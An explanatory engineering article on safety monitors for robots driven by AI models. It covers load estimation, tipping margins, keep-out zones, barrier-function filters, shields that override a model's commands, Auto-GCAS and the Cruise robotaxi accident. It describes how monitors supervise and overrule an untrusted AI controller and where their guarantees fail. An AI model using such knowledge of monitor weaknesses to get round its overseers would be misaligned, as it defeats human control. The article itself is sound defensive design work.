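A force and torque sensor in the wrist can also locate the load's centre of mass. At rest, the measured force equals the load's weight, and the moment (turning effect) equals the weight times the horizontal distance from the sensor to the centre of mass. A reading of 29.4 newtons and 2.94 newton-metres means a 3-kilogram load with its centre of mass 0.10 metres to one side of the sensor. If the hand is accelerating upwards, the load's mass is f/(g + a), where f is the measured force, g is gravitational acceleration and a is the hand's acceleration. A monitor that ignored an upward acceleration of 2 metres per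 second squared would calculate the 3-kilogram load's mass as 3.6 kilograms.

The height of the centre of mass is harder to find. The sensor measures a force f and a moment τ = r × f, where r is the position of the centre of mass relative to the sensor. *Wrench-Aware Admittance Control for Unknown-Payload Manipulation* (Gholampour and Beaver, 2026) proves that a single reading cannot determine r, because moving the centre of mass along the direction of the force leaves the moment unchanged. When the load is at rest, the force is vertical, so a tall load and a flat one can produce identical readings.

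One remedy is to tilt the load. *Cooperative Payload Estimation by a Team of Mocobots* (2025), on mobile robots that carry an object together, requires at least two static readings at different tilts. Gholampour and Beaver instead took readings while the arm was moving in a straight line, since acceleration changes the direction of the force. If a 3-kilogram load hangs 0.2 metres below the sensor, accelerating it sideways at 1 metre per second squared changes the moment by 0.6 newton-metres. In one representative trial, their estimate of the horizontal offset had a typical error of 3.5 millimetres. *Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026) reports errors of a few percent of the box's size, or roughly a centimetre, when two real arms held a box 300 millimetres long. The error in simulation was below 0.1 percent, so nearly all of the error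 with the real arms came from the hardware.

Measuring the load this way is harder when the robot moves slowly around people. Nadeau, Giamou and Kelly (2022), in *Fast Object Inertial Parameter Identification for Collaborative Robots*, explain that the speed limits on collaborative robot arms produce weak signals relative to the sensor noise, which makes existing methods slow and inaccurate. They compensate by approximating the dynamics and using information about the object's shape.

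### Keeping hold of it

These estimates assume that the object stays still in the gripper. Two fingers that each press with force F can support an object of mass m only if 2μF ≥ m(g + a), where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is gravitational acceleration and a is the arm's upward acceleration. For a 1-kilogram object and a coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 9.8 newtons when the arm is at rest and 11.8 newtons when it accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared.

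The gripper's motor current gives only a crude estimate of this force. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026), estimates from current were off by 4.20 newtons on average, compared with 0.91 newtons for estimates from deformation visible in camera images. *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?* (2026) evaluates its estimate of the minimum force 0.2 seconds after lifting begins, when the object has risen only 2 millimetres. A monitor with an accurate estimate then could tighten the grip or put the object down before it had far to fall. An off-centre load can also twist in the fingers even when they support its full weight. Gholampour and Beaver added high-friction material to the fingertips because this slipping corrupted their measurements.

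### Why the permitted load falls with reach

The farther a load is from a robot's shoulder, the more torque the shoulder needs to hold it. A shoulder with 60 newton-metres to spare after holding up the arm can support 12 kilograms at half a metre but only 6 at a metre. In practice the limit falls faster, because extending the arm also moves the arm's own mass outwards and leaves less torque to spare.

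Manufacturers publish the result as a curve or diagram. In Universal Robots' *Tool down motion* (2021), the user measures how far the load's centre of gravity lies from the axis of the tool and reads the largest permitted load off a curve. The principle is the same, with the offset at the wrist as the lever. The limit also depends on how long the arm carries the load. Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* lists a lift capacity of up to 11 kilograms for the arm on its four-legged robot Spot, but a continuous capacity of 5 kilograms at half a metre. According to ABB's *IRB 14050 Product Specification*, incorrect load data can damage an arm's motors, gearboxes and structure, and ABB provides a routine that identifies the load automatically.

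Cranes have the same problem. Their load charts give the heaviest permitted load for each combination of boom length and reach. A load-moment limiter applies the chart automatically. It measures the load and the boom's length and angle, calculates the reach, and stops any movement that would take the crane past its limit.

The chart also has to account for tipping. Kaur, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Dynamic Tip-Over during Mobile Crane Slewing using Input Shaping*, give the condition for a mobile crane. Dividing out gravity, it is

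M_s x_s ≥ M_b(cR − x_m) + m(R − x_m) + mx

The left side is the mass of the lower structure times its distance behind the tipping edge. On the right, M_b is the boom's mass, cR is the distance of its centre from the slewing axis, R is the reach, x_m is the distance from that axis to the tipping edge, and m is the load. The last term covers a load that has swung outwards by a distance x. Setting x to zero gives the static limit:

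m_max = [M_s x_s − M_b(cR − x_m)] / (R − x_m)

A longer reach reduces the top of this fraction and increases the bottom.

The static limit assumes that the load hangs straight down. Kaur and colleagues simulated a scale-model crane carrying its maximum static load, and several configurations tipped when the crane slewed, or rotated its boom sideways. This was expected, because a crane at its limit has no margin for outward swing. In their physical test, the model tipped when the swing grew during slewing, even though its load of 0.5 kilograms at a reach of 0.7 metres was below the static limit.

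They then adjusted the timing of the slewing commands so that the motion no longer excited the swing. In 42 trials with human operators, the average peak swing fell from 13.1 to 10.7 degrees. Some trials without the adjustment ended in a tip-over, but none with it did. On the model's 0.57-metre rope, a swing of 13.1 degrees moves the load outwards by 13 centimetres. A household robot carrying a shopping bag by its handles has a smaller version of this problem, which it cannot detect by weighing the bag.

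### The support polygon

A robot's support polygon is the shape a rubber band would make stretched around all its points of contact with the ground. A robot at rest on level ground stays upright as long as the combined centre of mass of the robot and its load lies above this polygon.

A wheeled robot might have a 60-kilogram base whose centre of mass is 0.25 metres behind the front edge of the support polygon. The centre of mass of its 10-kilogram arm is 0.4 metres beyond that edge, and the arm holds an 8-kilogram load 0.9 metres beyond the edge.

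| Part | Mass | Position relative to front edge | Mass × distance | Height | Mass × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 kg | 0.25 m behind | +15.0 kg·m | 0.3 m | 18.0 kg·m |
| Arm | 10 kg | 0.4 m beyond | −4.0 kg·m | 1.0 m | 10.0 kg·m |
| Load | 8 kg | 0.9 m beyond | −7.2 kg·m | 1.2 m | 9.6 kg·m |
| Total | 78 kg | | +3.8 kg·m | | 37.6 kg·m |

The static margin is 3.8 kilogram-metres, so the robot stays upright. At this reach it could hold up to 12.2 kilograms before tipping, so a load check that considered only the robot at rest would easily pass 8 kilograms. But the combined centre of mass is less than 5 centimetres behind the edge, and pressing down on the load with 41 newtons, about the weight of 4 kilograms, would tip the robot over.

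Driving uses up the margin quickly. When the robot brakes at a rate a, each part tends to keep moving forwards, which turns the robot about its front edge in proportion to the part's mass and height. The robot starts to tip when this effect equals the effect of gravity holding it down:

a_max = g × 3.8 / 37.6 ≈ 1.0 m/s²

Braking any harder lifts the rear wheels. The wheels need a friction coefficient of only 0.1 to brake that hard, so skidding would not prevent this. Without the load, the robot could brake at 3.9 metres per second squared. If it kept the load but pulled it in, so that the arm's centre was 0.1 metres beyond the edge and the load 0.3 metres beyond it, at the same heights, it could brake at up to 3.0 metres per second squared.

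Roboticists usually express this condition using the zero-moment point. *ZiMPedance* (2026), on four-legged robots that carry loads, defines it as the point on the ground about which the forces on the robot produce no net tipping moment. At rest, the point lies directly below the centre of mass. Braking with a deceleration of a moves it forwards by ha/g, where h is the height of the combined centre of mass, here 0.48 metres. Braking at 1 metre per second squared moves it nearly 5 centimetres, to the edge. *TOP* (2025) applies the same test to humanoids, whose support polygon changes with every step, which is one reason they need their own safety standard.

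Slopes have the same effect as braking. In the simplified model in *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026), a robot tips at the angle whose tangent equals the centre of mass's distance from the edge divided by its height. The example robot tips forwards at 5.8 degrees. Facing down a one-in-twelve wheelchair ramp (4.8 degrees), it can stand still but tips if it brakes at more than 0.17 metres per second squared. The rover's designers recommend a more restricted mode whenever the payload is unknown.

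That advice is sensible because small errors in the load estimate matter. If the load is actually 9 kilograms and 5 centimetres farther out, at the same height, the braking limit on level ground falls from 1.0 to 0.62 metres per second squared. The monitor also needs the load's height, which it cannot get from a single static wrist reading. A robot with a stable base can lift an object slightly, weigh it and put it back down, but *Heavy lifting tasks via haptic teleoperation of a wheeled humanoid* (2025) describes a robot that needs an estimate of the object's mass before grasping it, so that it can adjust its lean as soon as the grasp is complete.

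A monitor can also track the force on each wheel. If the example robot's rear wheels are 0.5 metres behind its front edge, they carry only 7.6 of its 78 kilograms, and that load falls to zero as the robot begins to tip. *Analytic Solutions for Wheeled Mobile Manipulator Supporting Forces* (2022) derives formulas for these forces and argues that the formulas remove the need to assume which edge the robot will tip over.

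### Tests of balance

Bostelman and Hong tested a moving robot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published the results as *Mobile Manipulator Stability Measurements* (2017). Their robot, an Adept Lynx with a UR5 arm, weighed more than 130 kilograms. They kept the arm folded and attached a bar that held a weight 0.79 metres to one side of the robot's centre of gravity. Small stabiliser wheels, 13 millimetres above the floor, caught the robot if it tilted. The robot drove a straight path with a right-angle turn and an approximate circle, at up to 1.5 metres per second.

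With no added weight, the robot never tilted onto the stabiliser wheels. It tilted somewhat with 4.5 kilograms and much more with 9, which is less than 7 percent of its own weight. Bostelman and Hong concluded that it would have tipped over without those wheels. When the robot stood still, the 9-kilogram load lowered the bar by 10 millimetres, to 1,123 millimetres above the floor. During the turn, the bar dropped as low as 1,090 millimetres, about the height at which the stabiliser wheels had touched the floor in a static test. The load also made the robot weave by about 100 millimetres to either side and overshoot the turn. The researchers considered the robot reliably stable at top speed only with its arm stowed.

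Manufacturers give similar advice. PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Safety and regulatory reference* describes the TIAGo robot as statically stable even in its most extreme pose with the maximum payload, but tells users not to drive it with the arms extended. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* recommends a maximum payload of 20.43 kilograms and warns that tall or off-centre payloads may affect performance even below that weight. Users can follow both rules without calculating anything, but they have to remember them. A hazard monitor could enforce the TIAGo rule simply by limiting the robot's speed whenever an arm is extended.

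A tilt alarm is a poor substitute for calculating the margin. The example robot cannot recover by itself once it tips forwards by 5.8 degrees, so an alarm would have to trigger before then. But an alarm set at 4 degrees would also stop the robot on the wheelchair ramp. Hello Robot's *tutorial safe coding* for its Stretch robot describes functions that stop the robot when it tilts too far or its sensors detect a drop. Both functions are off by default because they are "not robust to the normal operating conditions of the robot".

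### Zones on maps, at ledges and around machines

Some places, such as a stairwell or a room with an MRI scanner, are dangerous whatever the robot is carrying. An engineer can draw a forbidden zone around such a place on the robot's map. This is called a keep-out zone, or a geofence if the robot works outdoors, and it needs no visible boundary.

The robot's own sensors can find other zones as it moves, such as stairs and ledges. This works even in an unmapped building, but it depends on where the sensors point. MiR's *General safety precautions* for its mobile robots explains that the safety-rated laser scanners detect objects only in their own plane and that the robots cannot reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets. A horizontal scan above the floor also passes over a descending staircase without detecting it.

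Other zones move with a person or a machine, such as the area around a forklift or under a crane's load. The monitor has to track these continuously and allow for their speed, as it does in the separation formula. (Zones that depend on recognising an object, such as the space around a hot stove, require an object-aware monitor.)

A monitor can represent all of these with a signed distance field. This is a function d(p) that gives the distance from any point p to the nearest boundary of a forbidden zone. The value is positive outside the zone, zero on its boundary and negative inside. For a circular zone with centre c and radius R,

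d(p) = |p − c| − R

When the robot is outside several zones, d is the distance to the nearest one. For an irregular floor plan, software can calculate d in advance for every cell of a grid, so the monitor only has to look it up while the robot moves. If the zones move, software has to recalculate d each time. The monitor should measure d from whichever part of the robot is closest to a zone, including the arm and load, because an arm that extends 0.9 metres past the base will reach a zone first.

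The field also indicates how fast the robot is approaching a boundary, because d increases most steeply in the direction that leads directly away from it. A robot that drives parallel to a boundary isn't getting any closer, so it needs little room. For one that drives straight at a boundary, the buffer follows the earlier warehouse calculation, with the position error as the margin:

B = vt + v²/(2b) + e

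where v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, b its braking rate and e the largest error in its position. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a position error of 0.15 metres, the buffer is 0.30 + 0.56 + 0.15, or about 1.0 metre. The monitor must start braking before d falls below that value.

If the zone surrounds a forklift approaching at 2 metres per second, the forklift travels another 1.9 metres in the 0.95 seconds the robot takes to stop. The buffer then has to be 2.9 metres.

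The calculation also depends on the load. The robot in the balance example tips if it brakes at more than about 1 metre per second squared, half the rate assumed here. Braking at that limit would lengthen its buffer to about 1.6 metres and still leave no margin for balance. If the zone monitor used the higher rate, braking could tip the robot forwards at the top of the stairs. The balance check therefore has to set the braking rate for the zone check, and if braking can no longer stop the robot safely, the robot needs a different fallback.

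The monitor can leave out the position error for a ledge if a sensor measures the distance to the drop directly. But the sensor has to detect the drop early enough for the robot to stop. If it points at the floor 5 centimetres ahead of the wheels, a robot with the same reaction time and braking rate can travel at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

### When the position estimate is wrong

A map-based zone exists only in the robot's map, so the monitor calculates d, the distance to the zone's boundary, from the robot's estimated position rather than its real one. An error in that estimate cannot change d by more than the size of the error. If the error is at most 0.15 metres, adding 0.15 metres to the buffer is enough to cover it.

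This protection disappears if the error exceeds the allowance. Suppose the robot's position estimate is wrong by 0.8 metres, putting it 1.1 metres from the top of a staircase when it is really 0.3 metres away. The monitor allows a speed of 1.5 metres per second because 1.1 metres is more than the buffer. The robot needs 0.86 metres to stop, so it goes over the edge. Even a small fault can cause a position error. A robot that misjudges its heading by 2 degrees and drives 10 metres without correcting it ends up 0.35 metres to one side. A second monitor that uses the same position estimate would make the same mistake, but a sensor that detects the drop directly would not.

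Evidence on zone checks is less direct than evidence on balance. Bostelman and Hong drew forbidden lines on the robot's map on both sides of the circular path to keep it on course. With the off-centre weights, the robot still sometimes weaved from side to side or left the path completely, probably because it was tilting. They did not record whether it crossed a forbidden line, but the test shows that a robot can stray from its planned path even when forbidden lines constrain the plan.

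In *On Shaky Ground*, Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem at the end of an arm. They mounted arms on two lightweight carts and had each arm press a sander against a wall with a commanded force of 100 newtons. The controller held the tool at a fixed sideways position relative to the cart, so when the wheels were free and the cart moved, the tool moved with it. In the three such trials tracked by a camera on a fixed tripod, the tool ended up 96 to 103 millimetres from its starting point. In the two trials where the researchers locked the wheels partway through, the drift stopped within about a second.

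Each trial was run only once, and the carts had no motors. But a monitor that located the tool from the arm's joint angles and assumed a stationary base would have missed the base's movement. In the trials on the first cart, the error grew by about 3 millimetres per second, which would use up a 0.15-metre allowance in about 50 seconds. A robot that relies on a fixed allowance has to measure its position relative to the room again before the error exceeds that allowance.

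## How does the monitor overrule the robot's AI, and what should the robot do then?

A robot that detects the top of a staircase still has to stop in time, and a top-heavy one can tip over if it brakes too hard. A hazard monitor therefore needs the power to change the robot's commands and a safe manoeuvre to replace them with. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors that switch to another controller and monitors that correct the command they receive. Neither design depends on how the original commands are produced, so the same monitor can supervise a neural network, ordinary software or a human operator.

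### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the simpler controller as a verified baseline that takes over when safety conditions are threatened. On a robot driven by a VLA, the baseline might only brake or put down whatever the robot is holding.

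The monitor makes its decision in three steps:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed command would produce a moment later.
2. If that state lies in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
3. If not, the backup controller's command goes to the motors instead.

This works if the backup controller can keep the robot in the safe set from every state in that set, because the switch then always happens while the backup can still succeed.

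Calculating the whole safe set in advance is often impractical for a robot with many joints. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. The monitor accepts the command only if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends somewhere the robot can safely remain. For an arm carrying a kettle, the manoeuvre might be to lower the kettle onto a clear patch of table. The monitor would reject any movement that would leave the arm unable to reach such a patch without passing too close to the man. However, small errors in the model or the sensor readings grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

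The simulation also allows an untrusted planner to propose the backup manoeuvre, because the monitor checks each proposal before relying on it. If the planner fails to find a new safe path, the robot follows the last one that passed the monitor's check.

With Simplex, a company that replaces its VLA every few months does not have to verify the monitor and the backup again each time, provided that the robot's body and surroundings stay within the original assumptions. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the main controller. If it constantly steered the robot toward danger, the backup would be in charge most of the time and the robot would get little done.

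Designers also have to decide when the driving model gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the robot re-enters the safe set, it may repeat the same command and trigger another switch, making the robot jerk back and forth at the boundary. A latched monitor prevents this by keeping control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval. With a VLA, the release condition should also require new camera images, because any movements left over from the model's last series would start from a position the arm no longer occupies.

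### Correcting the command with a barrier function

Switching can be needlessly abrupt. A safety filter based on a barrier function instead reduces a dangerous command only as far as necessary.

Consider a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle. Let d be its distance from the obstacle and d_min the required clearance. The barrier function is

h = d − d_min

It is positive while the robot has room to spare, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative inside the required clearance. The filter then requires

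ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses, in units of one per second. The condition limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining room. When h is large, the robot may approach quickly. At the edge, h is zero and the robot may not approach at all.

Suppose the obstacle is 0.5 metres away, the required clearance is 0.2 metres, α is 2 per second and the driving model requests 1.0 metre per second. Then h is 0.3 metres. Because the obstacle is fixed, h shrinks at exactly the robot's speed v, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes

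v ≤ αh = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second

The filter reduces the command from 1.0 to 0.6 metres per second. A request for 0.4 would have passed unchanged.

If the model keeps requesting 1.0, the filter keeps lowering the permitted speed as the robot gets closer. The room left after t seconds is

h(t) = 0.3e^(−2t)

After one second, the robot is 0.24 metres from the obstacle and may move at no more than 0.08 metres per second. In the ideal case, its distance from the obstacle never quite falls to the required clearance. Any other speeds that satisfy the condition leave at least this much room, so the robot stays in the safe set.

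When a robot can move in several directions, many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter selects the one closest to the request by solving

minimise |u − u_des|² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where x is the state, u_des is the command that the driving model requested and u is the command that reaches the motors. If the model requests 1.0 metre per second forwards and 0.5 sideways, and the obstacle is directly ahead, the filter returns 0.6 forwards and 0.5 sideways. The robot keeps all of its sideways movement and may get round the obstacle without stopping.

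α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α at 5 per second, the robot could continue at 1.0 metre per second until it was 0.4 metres from the obstacle, then would have to begin braking at 5 metres per second squared. With α at 0.5 per second, it could move at only 0.15 metres per second when it was half a metre away.

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot arm that a person steers with help from software. Its function h is the smallest distance between the arm and an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The filter runs after the software blends the person's command with its own, because a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the person steers left of a post and the software steers right of it, the average goes straight into the post. For the same reason,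 nothing should alter a robot's command after it has passed through the filter.

Guler and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten people. The filter reduced the time the arm spent inside the safety margin and increased the arm's smallest clearance, while the arm performed its tasks about as well. Participants reported that it felt safer and interfered less. The guarantee was approximate because the solver works in finite steps and satisfies the condition only to within a numerical tolerance.

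### When the guarantee holds

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that formal guarantees hold only under their stated assumptions. The one-dimensional example makes several assumptions, and any of them can be false for a real robot.

The calculation assumes that the robot's speed can change instantly. Suppose it is already moving at 1.0 metre per second when the obstacle appears half a metre away, and that it tips over if it brakes at more than 1.0 metre per second squared. It needs half a metre to stop, so it reaches the obstacle even though the filter has correctly calculated a limit of 0.6. The remedy is to include braking in the barrier function:

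h = d − d_min − v²/(2b)

where b is the braking rate that the robot can safely use. With 0.3 metres of room and braking at 1.0 metre per second squared, h reaches zero at a speed of 0.77 metres per second. The filter then has to keep the robot below that speed before it gets so close, which requires seeing the obstacle earlier.

It also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a person approaches at 0.4 metres per second, the robot can use only 0.2 of the permitted 0.6. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 1.0. A robot with a wall behind it cannot do that, so no command satisfies the condition. This can also happen when two conditions conflict, for example when a robot has to back away from a person towards a staircase. Engineers must either show that a permissible command always exists or specify what the robot does when there is none.

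If the distance reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the real clearance may be that much smaller, so the filter should subtract 0.1 from h. The permitted speed then falls to 0.4 metres per second. The filter must also run often enough to slow the robot before it runs out of room. In the example, a command of 0.6 metres per second held for 0.6 seconds moves the robot 0.36 metres, more than the 0.3 metres of room it had. At ten updates a second, the robot would use only a fifth of its remaining room between updates.

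The robot has to start inside the safe set, and its motors must carry out the corrected command. The filter cannot prevent a collision if the wheels slip on a wet floor or someone places a chair against the robot while it is moving.

### A shield on a real robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a monitor of this kind on a physical robot. They divided the robot's AI into a large model, which interprets the task, and a small network, which selects the movements. The small network receives a short numerical summary from the large model, along with distance readings from a laser scanner. The network has only two layers of 32 units, so software can analyse its behaviour before the robot runs.

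The safety rules depend only on 11 distances measured across the half-circle in front of the robot. If the readings directly ahead fall to 0.2 metres or less, the robot may not move forwards. If an obstacle is that close on one side, the robot may not move forwards or turn towards that side. The rules don't consider the instruction or its purpose, so they amount to a hazard monitor that uses only sensor readings.

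For the real robot, the analysis certified that the small network obeyed the rules over 77.1 percent of its possible inputs, whatever summary the large model sent. Within that certified region, an error by the large model could send the robot to the wrong place but not make it break the rules. The certificate is statistical, with a target of at most 0.5 percent errors in the region at 97.6 percent confidence. For the remaining 22.9 percent of inputs, a shield checked each action while the robot was operating and replaced any that broke a rule.

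Corsi and colleagues ran a Hello Robot Stretch for 18 episodes with the shield on, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 percent of episodes, the same rate as with the shield off. The collision rate was zero with the shield and 27.8 percent without it, and the shield intervened in 7.8 percent of steps. The shield evidently prevented collisions, but 18 episodes are too few to establish that collisions are rare when it is on.

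In one failure, an external tracking system gave the robot a wrong position. The robot could no longer locate itself relative to its goal, but it still avoided obstacles because the shield used only the onboard laser scanner. This is good evidence for giving a monitor its own sensor where possible.

The design has weaknesses that the trial did not expose. When the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres, and the shield treats that direction as clear. But glass and very dark surfaces can reflect too little light back for a laser scanner to detect, so a missing reading is poor evidence that nothing is there. A more cautious monitor would slow the robot until the scanner gets a valid reading.

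The rules can also leave the robot without a permitted action. Its only choices are to move forwards, turn left or turn right. With obstacles within 0.2 metres on both sides, the rules forbid all three. Adding the option to stop would solve this for a wheeled robot on a level floor.

The rules also don't depend on the robot's speed. In the simulation used for training, the robot moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, or about 6 centimetres per step, so a threshold of 0.2 metres left it roughly three steps. The warehouse robot described earlier needs 0.75 metres to stop, even without a margin, so the same rule would intervene far too late.

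The simulations also show that a shield can reduce task success. With a small VLA as the large model, the shield replaced only 1.13 percent of actions and reduced the violation rate from 2.7 percent to zero, but the success rate fell from 80.1 to 68.2 percent. Corsi and colleagues point out that a replacement action may be close to the original without being the best alternative for the task. A monitor that rarely intervenes may therefore still affect the robot's work substantially.

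### How late should a monitor act?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which entered service on F-16 fighters in late 2014, is a well-developed example of a monitor that waits as long as possible before taking over. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9g, nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive, and the jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto-GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

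Auto-GCAS repeatedly predicts the path that an automatic recovery would follow if it began now, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path reaches the buffer, Auto-GCAS starts the recovery. The calculation is the same for a pilot who is disoriented, distracted or diving on purpose, so the system did not need to determine that this pilot was unconscious.

Auto-GCAS does use some task information. It must not take over during a landing, when the aircraft is supposed to touch the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause a collision. These exceptions work like the list that allows a kettle to touch a trivet.

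The developers of Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system for jets, ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that can take control can also cause a crash. If a navigation unit failed and gave the wrong direction for up, for example, the automatic recovery might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto-GCAS therefore checks its supporting systems and does not intervene if one of them has failed. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the same three principles for light aircraft.

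"Do not interfere" ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off. During development, one pilot thought that a single unnecessary climb would probably make pilots do so, and they would then have no protection. LeClair and colleagues report that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable existing terrain warnings that produce too many nuisance alerts. They define a nuisance alert as one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed.

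To quantify this, the developers defined the time available as how long the jet could delay a recovery and still just clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and triggered a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto-GCAS acts with less time than that available, the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 2016 dive, the jet was falling at more than 270 metres per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponds to more than 400 metres of height.

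Such a late intervention requires a powerful recovery. The F-16 system pulls up at 5g, while certified autopilots on civilian aircraft generally stay below 2g. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at a steady 200 metres per second would lose about 130 metres of height pulling out at 5g and about 510 metres at 2g. The weaker recovery therefore has to start much earlier, when the pilot may still be in control. LeClair and colleagues suggest that having several escape routes can partly compensate for a weaker recovery, since a gentle turn may avoid a mountain that a gentle climb would not clear.

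They report that Auto-GCAS has significantly reduced crashes of this kind in military fighters, where systems that relied on the pilot to act had not reduced them enough. There is much less evidence for light aircraft. An experimental version produced few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours and avoided the terrain when the testers recreated real accidents, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in its software. The FAA has separately evaluated the protection and nuisance activations of a version that NASA designed for light aircraft.

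Robots should not simply copy the 1.5-second rule, because it is based on what an alert pilot would do, and a robot driven by a VLA may have nobody watching it. Engineers could create a similar benchmark by having experienced operators watch robots approach hazards and press a button when they would step in. Waiting until the last moment is also much riskier around people than around mapped terrain, because a person at a table can get up and change how much time is left.

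How readily a monitor should intervene also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto-GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way, because a needless reopening does very little harm. A robot vacuum cleaner can likewise stop at any sign of a hazard, but an arm holding boiling water cannot, because stopping may itself put someone at risk.

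### When stopping is dangerous

No single response is safe for every robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that an immediate stop can be hazardous during balancing, load-bearing or physical contact. A fallback has to bring the robot to a state in which it can safely remain, and that state depends on the robot's body and what it is doing. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a ground vehicle at rest, an aeroplane circling in clear air and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

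**Hot or sharp objects.** An arm holding a full kettle should move it away from people, lower it onto a stable surface and then let go. The monitor should not simply cut the power, because the gripper could open or the arm could sag. It has to keep track of a clear surface within reach throughout the journey, because there may be none if it starts looking only after something goes wrong.

Some robot arms, such as Spot's, can lift loads that they cannot hold for long. If such an arm stops with a heavy load held out, it cannot stay in that position, so its fallback has to bring the load closer or put it down.

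**Drones.** Hovering gives a drone time to find a landing place, but it can hover safely only until its battery runs low. The fallback also has to start while the drone has enough charge to reach that place. Many runtime filters would not check whether it does. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* observes that related work focuses on dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to complete the mission.

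**Balancing humanoids.** A walking humanoid cannot stop by locking its joints, because its body is still moving forwards. In the standard simplified model, which treats the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg, it has to place its foot a distance of

v√(z/g)

ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. Here v is its forward speed, z the height of its centre of mass and g gravitational acceleration. At 1.0 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, the distance is 0.30 metres. If a toddler is sitting on that spot, the humanoid needs a different step, and its monitor has to find one within a fraction of a second.

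A monitor also has to keep checking after it approves an action, because conditions can change while the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. The system checks each action in advance, watches it as it runs, tries to recover if something goes wrong and lets a person take over. When conditions drifted during execution, the share of runs that continued unsafely fell from 100 percent to 22.2 percent. Comparison methods, including one modelled on RoboGuard, were as good at blocking actions beforehand but detected none of the problems that arose later.

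The recoveries succeeded in 90.7 percent of cases, but more than a fifth of the runs still continued unsafely. Qin and colleagues also found a trade-off between detecting more problems and letting the robot continue its work. The trials were simulated, so they do not show how often a physical arm could put down a slipping load in time.

### The Cruise accident

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

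Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that November. The car's collision detection system had registered the impact but classified it as a side collision. The software responded to side collisions by moving the car out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay stopped in a similar case.

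Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, since a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here the system chose that response because it had misclassified the collision. It would still have passed a test that checked only whether it detected impacts.

The accident suggests that a monitor should check its own fallback for hazards as strictly as it checks the driving model's commands. After hitting something, a car should not move until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or in front of it. If it cannot get that evidence, it should stay where it is and call for help. A stationary car poses some risk in traffic, but other drivers can often avoid it, while a person trapped under a moving car cannot get away. Doing nothing would be the wrong default for a drone or a humanoid in mid-step.

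### What the specification must fix

A rule such as "the robot shall stop if a person is in danger" leaves the important decisions to whoever writes the code. An adequate specification must state the signal, threshold, deadline, response and authority. The specification for the arm that carries a kettle past a seated man might read as follows.

| Item | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What the monitor measures, and how it treats missing data | Distance from the arm and kettle to the nearest person. If the sensor loses track of him, assume he is at the nearest point it cannot see. |
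| Threshold | When it intervenes | When the arm could no longer stop at least 1.0 metre from him |
| Deadline | The longest delay before the motors respond | 0.1 seconds |
| Response | The manoeuvre, and an alternative if it is blocked | Move away and lower the kettle onto a clear surface. If there is none, hold it level, away from him, and sound an alarm. |
| Authority | Whose command takes priority, and who restores control | The monitor outranks the driving model, which resumes only after the kettle is down and it has new images. |

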